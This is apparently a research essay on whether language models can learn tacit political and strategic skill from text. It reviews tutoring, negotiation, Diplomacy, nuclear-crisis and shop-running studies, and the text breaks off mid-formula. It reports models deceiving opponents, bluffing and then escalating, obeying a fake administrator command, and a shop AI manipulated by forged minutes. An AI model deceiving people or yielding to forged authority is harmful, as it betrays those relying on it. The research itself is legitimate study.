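The study used an existing collection of 700 online conversations between tutors and young children, each ending with a mistake by the child. For every mistake, the collection includes the novice tutor's actual reply and a better one that an expert teacher wrote later. The researchers who assembled it had also interviewed four expert tutors about how they decide what to say, and used the interviews to build a three-step guide in which the tutor works out the type of error, picks a strategy and identifies the intention behind it.

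Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations, as many as it could process at once, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process as a series of steps. It wrote one version freely and another with only three steps, to match the experts' guide. For comparison, it wrote a third version without seeing any conversations. Then 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics each replied to five children's mistakes after reading one of the four guides or no guide.

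GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far the novices' average scores fell below the experts' scores for replies to the same mistakes.

| Guide the novices read | Gap between experts and novices |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's steps, without conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's three steps, from conversations | 0.46 |
| The experts' own account | 0.43 |
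| GPT-4o's steps, from conversations | −0.09 |

The free version based on conversations closed the gap and scored 0.517 points higher than the experts' own account on a ten-point scale, a difference too large to put down to chance. Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi's claim that we know more than we can tell.

This result is weaker support than it looks, because most of the advantage was in tone. Novices who read GPT-4o's conversation-based steps scored 0.82 points higher on caring than those who read the experts' account, but the difference in usefulness was too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-4o's second step was to acknowledge the child's effort and its last was to offer encouragement, and about 60% of the replies from novices who read these steps opened with something like "Good try". The experts had mentioned encouragement in their interviews, so they could state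 this knowledge, but the guide lists it as one of about ten possible strategies, where a beginner could easily miss it. GPT-4o's steps made it more prominent, based on how often the experts acted on it.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the model found something specific to mathematics. GPT-4o wrote replies using either its conversation-based steps or general advice on correcting students from two university websites. Overall scores were about the same, but the conversation-based steps produced more useful replies, by 0.40 and 0.60 points. Results were unstable when GPT-4o drew its steps from one to three conversations, but with larger samples the replies consistently scored higher than the experts' own. A few examples should have been enough if the model had only been copying a friendly style.

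The results depend heavily on which model reads the text. Two Claude models from 2025 largely reproduced the results for model-written replies, but Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from early 2024, did not. Its conversation-based steps were no better than having no guide, and worse than the experts' account. When a model fails to recover tacit knowledge from a text, the failure may therefore be due more to the model's limits than to what the text lacks.

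The scoring is a weakness of the study. When eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies, their ranking correlated fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (0.71), but less well on usefulness (0.54). The study did not measure whether the children learned more or whether the novices remembered the advice a week later.

But the main limit is that the method was tested on tutoring. A child who says that four cookies minus three leaves ten is not trying to hide the mistake, and wants the same outcome as the tutor. The whole exchange is also typed, so the model receives everything the tutor saw. A senator who is about to break a promise has reasons to hide it, and his expression may be the only sign. Cho and colleagues say that sales and negotiation remain untested. Even if the method worked there, it would require a few hundred records of good negotiators at work, and whips do not keep transcripts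 of their informal conversations.

### Help desks

Customer support is a little closer to politics, because the agent often has to calm an annoyed stranger. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant to use during customer conversations. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that the agents got it at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet.

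According to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on AI in business, newer and less-skilled agents became substantially better at solving problems and satisfying customers, while the most skilled and experienced agents gained little. The less-skilled agents also began to write more like the skilled ones.

We would expect this pattern if the assistant had learned the habits of good agents and passed them on, because beginners would benefit most and the best agents would receive advice they already followed. But the assistant also supplied relevant information, and a beginner who can find the right instructions quickly will do better without learning any tacit skill. The beginners may have sounded more like experts partly because they knew the answer.

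Neither explanation gives the assistant skills beyond those of the best agents. A model that can only imitate experts should end up about as good as they are. That limit would not do much to reassure a sceptic about political skill, since a system as good as the best party whips would already be formidable, and people could run many copies of it.

### Judgment tests and predicted experiments

Psychologists test social skill with situational judgment tests, which describe an awkward situation, usually at work, and ask which response would be best. The Army's tests of tacit knowledge took this form. In 2024 Justin Mittelstädt and colleagues gave an established test to five chatbots and 276 people, and three of the chatbots did significantly better than the people. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) cites their work as a sign that models can approximate some human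 judgments, but warns that the match is uneven and that models' answers can vary less than people's.

High scores on situational judgment tests are not surprising. The best answer is usually the one that a panel of experts prefers, and the written record is full of advice from such people. A model that can reproduce the consensus will score well whether or not it could carry out the advice. The tests require only advice, and some people give good advice but behave foolishly, so the link between scores and performance can be weak for people too, as it was for most of the Army's officers.

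Models may also miss what people want but do not say. *You Are Rejected!* (2025) gave language models a company's personality questionnaire for software engineers. The models tended to choose the traits of an ideal worker in general rather than those this employer needed. Inferring an employer's unstated interests is like inferring the boat seller's minimum price, which is the kind of inference pretraining is supposed to encourage. The study used one questionnaire and ran each model only once, so the result may not hold more widely.

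Predicting the results of experiments is a harder test, because the answer does not depend on anyone's opinion. Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer published the best-known study in *Nature* in 2026. In a 2024 version, they collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects and more than 105,000 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how different Americans would answer after reading each experiment's materials. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments whose results were unpublished when the model's training data ended, so the model was not just remembering results.

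This is probably the best evidence that models learn regularities about people that no author has stated. No text contained the results of the unpublished experiments, so the model must have predicted them from what it had learned about how Americans react by reading some mixture of arguments, surveys, news and earlier experiments.

Researchers still disagree about how much to conclude from such results. One critique is titled *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026). A simulated sample can look realistic, with the right share of people supporting a policy and the right gap between young and old, and still be wrong about whether a message would raise or lower support. This objection applies less to Ashokkumar and colleagues, who compared the treatment effects themselves. But *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) asks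 what even a correct match would prove, and proposes benchmark checks for such simulations.

GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 should be read with caution, partly because the 70 experiments were so different that many comparisons between them were easy. Some kinds of treatment usually have large effects and others hardly any, and a forecaster who knows this will get a high correlation without understanding any particular case. The campaign professionals who barely beat chance in Broockman and colleagues' study had a harder job because they had to compare short, similar written messages, so GPT-4's result does not show that it would have beaten them. GPT-4 was also predicting the average reaction of thousands of strangers, whereas a whip has to predict what one senator will do.

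### Collins on talk and text

The sociologist Harry Collins has made perhaps the most careful case that reading cannot replace belonging to a group. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he compares how children and language models learn. A child first learns from a few trusted people, who consistently call the same object by the same name. Collins speculates that this is also how children acquire the idea of truth. They later join other groups through school and work. A language model, by contrast, starts with written language, which children learn only at school, and is trained on the writing of experts and cranks together. Developers try to correct the result afterwards. Collins also objects to treating the internet as the sum of human knowledge.

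*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) supports this view with a case from physics. Collins sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard method of detecting the waves. Its author was a physics professor, and one reader remarked that he clearly knew how to write a scientific paper. The physicists still decided to ignore it. Their reasons included its style, an author and journal they had never heard of, and a theme they considered out of date. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make these judgments mainly by talking in small, closed groups, and language models have no access to those conversations.

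But several of these reasons are evident from published text. A model can learn that an author has few accomplishments, that a journal's contributors mostly cite one another, and that respectable physicists stopped discussing a theme years ago. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on similar demarcation criteria" by reading. They doubt that physicists would accept a statistical measure of relevance in place of their own understanding, especially since it could rule out every really new idea. That worry is fair for science, but it matters less to someone trying to gain power, who can do well by knowing what a group currently takes seriously.

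Their point about timing is harder to answer. In the early days of a type of gas laser, scientists who worked from the circuit diagram naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. Groups with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame above the electrode. This kept one wire short, which turned out to be essential. Newcomers could learn the arrangement from colleagues before most people understood why it worked, and explanations were published only later. Politics must have many such delays. For example, party members may learn from each other how much disloyalty the leadership will forgive months before a journalist writes about it, and it may have changed by then.

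Collins and Thorne call the models' apparent gains in reasoning an illusion. They think models improve because people have written down more of the answers, or because developers have put in corrections by hand. This explanation does not fit the recent record in mathematics. According to Patel's November essay, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and there was no written solution for a model to copy. The explanation may hold better for a group's customs, which a model cannot deduce from first principles.

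An older idea of Collins's supports the opposite view. *Expertise revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) discusses interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a practice, learned through talk alone. (Evans here is the sociologist Robert Evans, not the political scientist who studied whips.) Sports coaches who never played the sport and some specialist journalists may have it. In its strongest form, the idea is that such a person could in principle do as well as a practitioner on any test that uses only language.

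After nearly a decade among gravitational wave physicists, Collins passed as one of them in a written test of technical questions, though he had never practised physics. The test excluded mathematics, and the organisers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. He and Evans also tested people who had been blind from a very early age. They expected to find the point at which talk could no longer make up for missing experience, but did not.

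If they are right, nobody needs to have done an activity, or even to have the body for it, to understand it as practitioners do. That would remove one common argument against language models but leave Collins's view that the learner must take part in the right conversations. He illustrates this view with an argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American gravitational wave detector. Barish said that a small prototype had already reduced background noise to the level that the full-size machine needed, so the rest was engineering. In his notes on the argument, Collins challenges readers to think of a reply before going on, and warns that a clear book can make people feel they understand a science when they do not. He himself had replied by asking whether the prototype had run in the configuration that the full-size machine would use, which it had not.

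Most readers probably fail this challenge, but the transcript now gives them the answer and an example of how to question an expert who seems to have won. Someone who had read thousands of such arguments might well have thought of the question. A language model should be compared with that person rather than with someone who has read one good book.

Collins and Evans write that "practice cannot be learned from conversation, only an understanding of practice". The gap between the two is wide in physics, where talking about a detector does not build one, but narrower in politics, where bargaining, reassuring and threatening are mostly done in words. A system fluent in the language of whips would already have part of a whip's skill. It would also have to keep its fluency current, because Collins and Evans expect the language to decay in anyone who loses contact with practitioners.

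### Gaps and flattery

Some uncertainty will remain however well a model reads. In the boat example, a quarter of the sellers who stall have a high minimum price, and even a model that has learned the pattern perfectly cannot identify which ones from stalling alone. More signs would help, if the sellers give any. Otherwise, the model would have to get the information from someone who has it.

Asking can work well when people are willing to answer. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) had a language model question other models, which played the staff of imaginary companies, about the contents of a data table. It followed their suggestions about whom to ask next and recovered the full description in 94.9% of 864 simulations, sometimes without reaching the one specialist who knew everything. The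 simulated employees had nothing to gain by lying, whereas members of a legislature often do.

People also write to mislead. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey. *Thirteen Days*, his memoir of the crisis, does not present this as part of a deal. Theodore Sorensen, who edited the book after Kennedy's death, admitted in 1989 that he had cut the diaries' explicit account of the deal. For twenty years, anyone who studied the memoir to learn how to handle a crisis would have learned the wrong skill, because they would have thought that firmness alone had won when a secret concession had helped.

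The ambassador's cable about the meeting later became public, as did recordings of the White House discussions. Using these records, a reader can correct the memoir and learn how memoirs tend to flatter their authors. A model trained on many such pairs might apply similar corrections to memoirs that nobody has been able to check. But pretraining does not favour the truth over the flattering version. The best prediction of the next sentence in *Thirteen Days* is what Kennedy would claim, even if it is false. Whether the model draws on the facts of the deal when someone asks for advice depends on the question and on its later training.

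Official records can be just as unreliable. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, provincial statistics in Mao's China exaggerated the harvests. The central authorities took crops based on these figures, and more than 30 million people starved. The essay predicts that officials will shape the documents AI systems read, as they have shaped statistics. It also says that statistical models do well on common cases at the expense of rare ones, and much of what decides a struggle for power is rare.

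Repression also leaves gaps in the written record. The Knight essay notes that dictatorships deter the open dissent that might have helped a model predict the next revolt. Plotters have good reason to burn their letters, and the plans that survive in detail are often those of plotters the police caught. A model that learned about conspiracy from court records would therefore learn more about how plots fail than about how they succeed.

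## How do language models perform in political and strategic contests?

Language models learn mostly by producing what people write, so an obvious worry is that they resemble Ryle's adviser, who gives good advice but behaves foolishly. Researchers have therefore tested models with no special training in contests where good advice alone does not bring success. These include board games in which players often break alliances, a simulated nuclear crisis, mock coalition talks and running a small shop. Because the models nearly always talk fluently about strategy, their results matter more than what they say.

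### Diplomacy without special training

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each running one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Of the board's 75 provinces, 34 contain supply centres. Each centre lets the player who holds it maintain one army or fleet, and a player who holds 18 centres wins. In every round the players talk in private, then write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. Units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province fails unless another unit supports it. That unit often belongs to another player, whose promise of support is not binding.

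Cicero, a system that Meta trained for Diplomacy, played at a human level in 2022. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary chatbot models on the same game. They wrote software that describes the board in words, lists the legal moves and passes messages between players. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Its score depended on how long it survived, how many centres it held and, if it won, how early.

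Larger models generally scored higher, and the scores correlated at 0.65 with the models' ratings from ordinary chatbot users. All the models made elementary mistakes. Between 6% and 14% of their orders were invalid, although the software had shown them which were legal.

The two best players were OpenAI's o3 and Kimi-K2, a Chinese model. Players in Diplomacy usually become less popular as their armies grow, but o3 stayed on good terms with the others even when it was winning. This did not obviously help it, since its lead over Kimi-K2 in games with messages was small enough that it could have been due to chance. When the researchers banned messages, the lead grew to 3.1 points, which was probably not due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that friendly relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies.

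In a separate experiment, a model playing Turkey had to win over the other powers, all of which considered it an enemy. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command to obey shifted allegiances more than twice as far as the best argument, honest or dishonest. The recipients were all copies of one small model. A foreign minister would not fall for the fake command, and there is no way to tell how many of the other successes also depended on the model's weaknesses.

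Small models tended to leave their units where they were, a strategy that rarely wins. The researchers rewrote the prompt to encourage attacks, telling the model that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". With the new prompt, Devstral-Small's record as France rose from 3 wins in 10 to 9 in 10.

Encouraging the model to play boldly could not have given it years of missing experience, so it must already have had most of the ability it needed. That counts against the sceptic's inference that a text-trained system lacks the skill if it plays badly. But someone had to watch the games, notice that the model was too timid, and decide that it should be bolder. Machiavelli thought that matching character to circumstances was the hard part. Boldness was right against weak opponents, but good ones might have united against the model.

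Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, studied how people and models talk, using a model to label eight tactics in messages from about 4,000 games between people on the WebDiplomacy site. Players who used any of the tactics more tended to gain more centres that year. The strongest correlation was for discussing moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). These correlations don't show that the talk caused the gains, because more people want to make plans with a player who is doing well, and players who write more use more of every tactic.

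Li and colleagues then took 1,000 moments from these games and had three small models write the next message. The models reassured their partners less than people did and said less about their own thoughts and feelings. A model specialised in reasoning about mathematics and code was the least like a person. Further training on messages from successful human players narrowed these differences. The models did not play on from these moments, so it is unclear whether sounding more human would have won them more games.

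### Playing against people

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models play against people. They thought Diplomacy rewards planning more than dealing with others, so they designed a simpler game based on Risk. Four players compete for 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of conquering two particular regions. Players see only the territories they hold or border. Once a turn, a player can open a private conversation with an opponent, and either can later break any promise made in it. The game was new, so the models could not have memorised how to win it.

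Forty students and academics at Berkeley played 82 games, each against three models. Models then played from the same starting positions, also against other models.

| | People | Average model | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops given, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

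The Berkeley players won nearly twice as often as the average model, but no more often than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. With 82 games, their true win rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 52%, so there may be a moderate gap between them and Gemini in either direction. If making and breaking alliances takes a lifetime of dealing with people, the players should have beaten every model. However, they were amateurs who had received the rules and no advice, and an experienced negotiator might have done better.

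Gemini won, but it bargained differently from the human players. It promised opponents troops about eight times as often as people did, rarely haggled, and kept more of its agreements. Its private reasoning showed that it sent deceptive messages in 31% of its negotiations. The people drove harder bargains and gave little away. Both approaches worked about equally well against these opponents, who accepted most proposals. Human opponents would have been a harder test of both.

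When the researchers barred a model from negotiating in this game, its win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3%. Prompts to demand better terms and to seek more support from opponents each raised the rate from 22.2% to 30.9%, and a prompt to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7%. As in Diplomacy, a short instruction brought out ability that the models had not been using. A likely reason, which O'Neill and colleagues mention, is that developers train models to be helpful assistants, which makes them poor rivals. Losses with this cause come from habits taught in that training rather than from a failure to learn good habits from text.

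In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models played 54 one-on-one war games in which they could send messages, propose ceasefires and issue ultimatums. They did all three often but almost never completed a deal. Refusing deals may have been sensible rather than a failure of diplomacy, because each player's goal was to destroy the other's base. With only one winner, a ceasefire that helps one side usually hurts the other.

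### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026), who studies defence at King's College London, had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn went as follows.

1. Each model assessed the situation, including how far it could believe its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
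3. It chose a public signal, which announced what it intended to do.
4. It chose an action from a list of 30, which ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the signal.
5. The program revealed both sides' actions together and moved territory between them. With a small probability, an accident made an action more extreme than the model had chosen, and the opponent was not told that it was an accident.

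Payne measured bluffing by recording the models' signals separately from their actions. Across 21 games and 329 turns, the models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 kept to its signals in 84% of its low-level actions, but it went beyond them in 70% of its middle-level actions and 60% of its most extreme ones. Payne concludes that it was building trust when the stakes were low and exploiting that trust when they rose.

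Some of that pattern would appear even if Claude had no plan. Payne sorted the turns by what Claude did, and an unusually extreme action is likely to exceed whatever came before it, just as very tall people are usually taller than their parents. Claude's private reasoning is better evidence of a plan, because Claude sometimes described exploiting its reputation. But Payne acknowledges that a model can describe a strategy that didn't cause its move.

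The results depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself.

| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Claude's win rate fell from 100% in games without a deadline to 33% in games with one, while that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 0% to 75%. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and predictable, and its opponents exploited this over time. When it faced certain defeat on a known date, it attacked forcefully late in the game.

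These percentages come from very few games. If deadlines made no difference, a reversal as complete as Claude's would still happen about 6% of the time, as would one as complete as GPT-5.2's. The two reversals are not independent, because three of Claude's four losses under a deadline were wins for GPT-5.2. The deadlines also came with different stories, and a model told that its regime is about to fall may behave differently for that reason, regardless of the deadline.

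Individual games are more informative about the models' judgment. In one, GPT-5.2 showed restraint against Gemini for 18 turns. Gemini then predicted a large conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of threatening more than it did, but GPT-5.2 launched a campaign of nuclear strikes on the final turn, which an accident turned into total war. In another game, Claude was close to outright victory on the second-to-last turn. Claude saw GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve, but GPT-5.2 then escalated and won.

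Claude and Gemini missed a standard lesson of introductory game theory. A player who will never meet an opponent again has no further use for a reputation, so may behave differently on the last turn than on any turn before it. This lesson surely appeared many times in the models' training data. Gemini wrote, in a different game, that "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, and then failed to predict one. Both models resembled Ryle's stupid chess player, who knows the maxim but doesn't see that it applies.

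This supports the sceptic's view that knowing about strategy is different from being good at it, but it gives no reason to think that the missing skill comes from human experience. Israeli intelligence made a similar mistake in October 1973, after Egypt had mobilised repeatedly without attacking. GPT-5.2's good timing also required only counting the turns until the deadline given in its instructions, not intuition.

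Payne expected newer models to supersede these three quickly, and their makers have since released much stronger ones, so the strategic "personalities" he describes may already be out of date. The effect of a deadline is worth testing again, because a model that seems restrained in a trial without one may not be in a crisis.

### Why no model ever backed down

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender. No model ever chose one, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which happened 45 times.

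King's College's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), led with nuclear threats instead. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* mocks such headlines with its title. The title is accurate about the study, since two of the three times a model reached all-out nuclear war were accidents, but it is absurd as a claim about the real world.

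The refusal to concede has at least two possible causes. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute it to the written record. Both study nuclear escalation with human players, and they note that the classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained only on officials' public statements will therefore overestimate how ready leaders are to fight.

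This is one of the better examples of political knowledge that text lacks, but it is missing only because people kept it private, like the deal left out of Robert Kennedy's memoir. Panda and Reddie recommend writing more about restraint and how to end wars, which would make little sense if the knowledge could not be written down.

The other possible cause is the scoring. In each turn, the side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a big enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession lost territory and got nothing in return. Kennedy and Khrushchev could trade missiles in Turkey for missiles in Cuba, and both would have lost their countries in a nuclear war. The change in territory was visible to Payne's models after each turn, but the rules for winning did not reward them for avoiding war.

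Rerunning the games with a reward for avoiding nuclear use would help to separate these explanations. If the models still never conceded, that would strengthen the case against their reading. Comparing them with human players would also help. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in the same imaginary crisis between the United States and China, although those models were older.

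Payne's instructions may also have encouraged the drama. They described one side's leader as unpredictable, theatrical and tolerant of risk. When Gemini then explained that its "reputation for unpredictability" was a tool, which Payne compares to Nixon's "madman theory", it may have been following its assigned role. But each model played both leaders, and Payne found that its style persisted, so the role cannot explain all of its behavior.

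### Bills and coalitions

Forecasting what will happen to a bill is closer to a whip's work, and the forecasts can be checked against the real outcome. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested this on laws and policies about AI from many countries. Most such bills fail. Of 558 in the US Congress since 2015, only 14 became law, so someone who always predicted failure would be right 97% of the time. *GPS-BENCH* therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct forecasts for measures that passed with the share for those that failed, so that guessing scores 0.5.

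| What the forecast used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The text of the bill | 0.80 |
| Only where it was proposed | 0.86 |
| The text and earlier related events | 0.89 |

A model given the text of a bill forecast its outcome worse than a simple rule based only on which government was considering it. Adding the events leading up to the bill helped, but the best forecast was only slightly better than the simple rule. Le and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as their main model because its training data ended in 2021, before any of the test bills were decided. A current model would probably do better, but its training data might include some of the outcomes. The researchers have also stored 68 forecasts about pending bills, which they can score after Congress adjourns in January 2027.

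They also tried to simulate the politics, with separate models playing the companies and officials that a policy affects. A single model given the whole situation scored 0.77 out of 1 at predicting whom a policy would help or harm. Separate models scored 0.65, rising only to 0.70 after three rounds of discussion. In one simulation, the models playing NVIDIA and Microsoft each proposed that the two companies jointly supply computing power to researchers. Both companies did contribute, but separately, as two of six firms supporting a federal programme, and the simulation missed the government's role in bringing them together.

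Le and colleagues acknowledge that the records describe lobbying and public statements much better than private negotiation. The results are therefore better evidence of how much the models can do with public information than of whether they have a whip's skill.

Coalition talks depend even more on private bargaining. *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) simulated the talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders. Models representing three parties argued for four rounds on each of 22 subjects, and another model drafted the agreement. Ordinary models were too neutral to defend a party's position for long, so the researchers trained each one on its party's manifesto. The need for this extra training is more evidence that models' usual training makes them too agreeable for politics, though the simulation itself did not test unmodified models.

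In all three runs, the nationalist N-VA had the most influence on the agreement. Clauses the researchers could trace to a manifesto were also more likely to appear in the real agreement than clauses the models had invented. The N-VA's influence is less impressive than it sounds, because the N-VA was the largest party, the drafting model was a copy of the N-VA's, and the researchers had told it how much voting power each party held. They had also chosen the three parties that formed the real government, so the models didn't have to work out who could govern with whom, which is much of the skill in a real negotiation.

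### Advice to people in politics

A model could also influence politics as an adviser. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models 15 Romanian bills and asked for the reasons behind each one. Another model compared the answers with the official explanations. The three best models averaged about 4.6 out of 5 for overall similarity, and the others averaged between 3.75 and 4.

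The models did well on standard bills, such as those that copy a European directive into national law. When a bill had an unusual political background, they invented plausible reasons for it. Someone new to Bucharest might do the same, but would be more likely to ask a colleague first. Claude Haiku 4.5 often found the right kind of argument but supported it with incorrect legal references.

The test also rewards a limited kind of understanding, because an official explanation contains only the reasons that a bill's sponsors are willing to publish. If a deputy proposed a bill to embarrass a rival, a model that identified that motive would score lower than one that said the bill was meant to improve administrative efficiency.

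Language models do worse at advising peacemakers on potentially violent conflicts. In *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026), the Institute for Integrated Transitions, an organisation that works on conflicts, scored six chatbots' advice on situations from its work in Mexico, Sudan and Syria. The chatbots averaged 37.1 out of 100, and none reached the pass mark of 50. ChatGPT scored highest, with 47.0.

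The average had been 26.7 a year earlier. Another gain of that size would bring the average close to a pass in 2027, but one year's improvement is weak evidence of a trend, and Gemini's score fell. IFIT wrote the scoring scheme, so the scores partly measure agreement with its own approach to mediation. IFIT has asked developers to change their models' standing instructions and training, which suggests it thinks at least some of the faults can be fixed.

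### Running a shop

These exercises leave out real customers, who want things and don't follow a script. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. It easily found suppliers for unusual requests, but the shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and customers talked it into discounts and free goods. When an employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, the model agreed and announced that the discounts would end, but it was offering them again within days.

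In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters gave the shop's AI manager forged board minutes suspending its authority. The shop then gave its stock away and ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Anthropic's own shops did better once they had newer models and better tools for tracking costs.

Lack of written advice does not explain these failures at shopkeeping. Books on retail routinely advise charging more than the goods cost, and the model accepted this as soon as someone mentioned it. But it could not keep to a policy while a series of friendly people asked for exceptions. A party whip has to resist that kind of pressure every week. A human manager would have telephoned a board member about the forged minutes, but the model had only documents and messages to go on, and these came from the people who were deceiving it.

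Both trials used models that are now old, and many of the customers were trying to trick the models for fun. Politicians also face people who try to trick them, but a senator caught forging minutes would face consequences, whereas the shop's customers risked nothing.

### What the games provide for free

All these contests start the model in a position that a politician would have to win. In Diplomacy, France begins with three supply centres and six other powers who must at least read its messages. Payne's models begin as heads of state with nuclear arsenals. A newcomer to politics has to persuade strangers to return a call, and much of political skill goes into reaching positions like these.

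Games also end, so GPT-5.2 could sacrifice its reputation on the last turn without facing the consequences in a later crisis, whereas Lyndon Johnson needed the same senators again the following week. A few dozen turns are enough to show whether a model can build trust and exploit it, but not whether it could keep a coalition together for ten years while its members aged, quarrelled and lost their seats.

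Language models are already strong at persuading voters, which comes closer to gaining real power. Lucau and Voicu cite experiments with more than 19,000 people in which all seven models tested were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. Making a deal depends more on standing and trust than advertising does. People may also treat a negotiator differently once they know it is a machine, which is the subject of *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026).

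A model that works for a person can rely on that person's standing. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares AI systems that advise, coach or negotiate for someone in talks among several parties. In real politics, researchers could compare two groups of similar town councillors, one using models to draft letters and plan negotiations and the other relying on human staff. This would test political skill better than another tournament, but it would have to run for several years and cover at least one election.

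## Can practice and feedback supply what text leaves out?

Most people learn to ride a bicycle within a few days of practice, while hardly anyone learns from a manual. If political skill is similar, a model might learn through practice what it cannot learn from reading. The sceptical argument rules this out with its fifth premise, that a model cannot acquire the skill with modest resources by interacting with people or simulations of them.

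Learning from interaction takes many attempts, a score that separates good attempts from bad ones, and a setting that behaves like the real one. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition are much the same. But if somebody can build a good enough copy of the real setting, a machine can practise in it millions of times, which people mostly can't do.

### Why self-play was enough for Go

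Go is easy to simulate because its rules describe the whole game. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and practised against itself. It then won all 100 games against the earlier program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Self-play also suits Go because the game has two players, and whatever one wins the other loses. In a balanced game of this kind, some strategy will at least break even on average against any opponent, and self-play can find it with enough computing power. A player who uses that strategy does not need to know anything about the opponent's habits.

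This guarantee disappears when players can gain by cooperating. Suppose France and Germany can capture Belgium together, either by France attacking with German support or by Germany attacking with French support. Both plans work equally well, but only if both players choose the same one. A program that has practised with copies of itself will settle on one plan, and if human players have settled on the other, its orders will fail every time. Language is the extreme case, because two copies that invented their own way of talking would almost certainly not invent English.

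Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, found this problem in the version of Diplomacy that bans messages between players. Their program DORA learned entirely from self-play. In a two-player variant, it beat top human players, averaging a score of 78% after an adjustment for luck. In the full seven-player game, they tested it against SearchBot, an older program that had learned from human games. The table shows the score of one player against six copies of another, which would be 14.3% if they were equally good.

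| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% |
| A self-play program that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |

SearchBot did far worse alone among copies of DORA than DORA did alone among copies of SearchBot, so DORA was not a weak player. Each program had learned to play against players like itself. Even two versions of DORA from separate training runs each did badly among copies of the other.

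These results support the sceptic on one point. No amount of thinking about the rules will reveal which of several equally good customs a group follows, so a learner has to get this knowledge from the group, as Collins says of collective knowledge. But the last row suggests that records of the group's games can supply a good deal of it. (SearchBot is itself a program, so this is only indirect evidence about play with real people.)

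### Staying close to human play

The same group's next program, Diplodocus, practised against itself but paid a penalty for straying from human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe a method in which the chance of choosing a move is roughly proportional to

how often people choose it × e^(value of the move ÷ λ)

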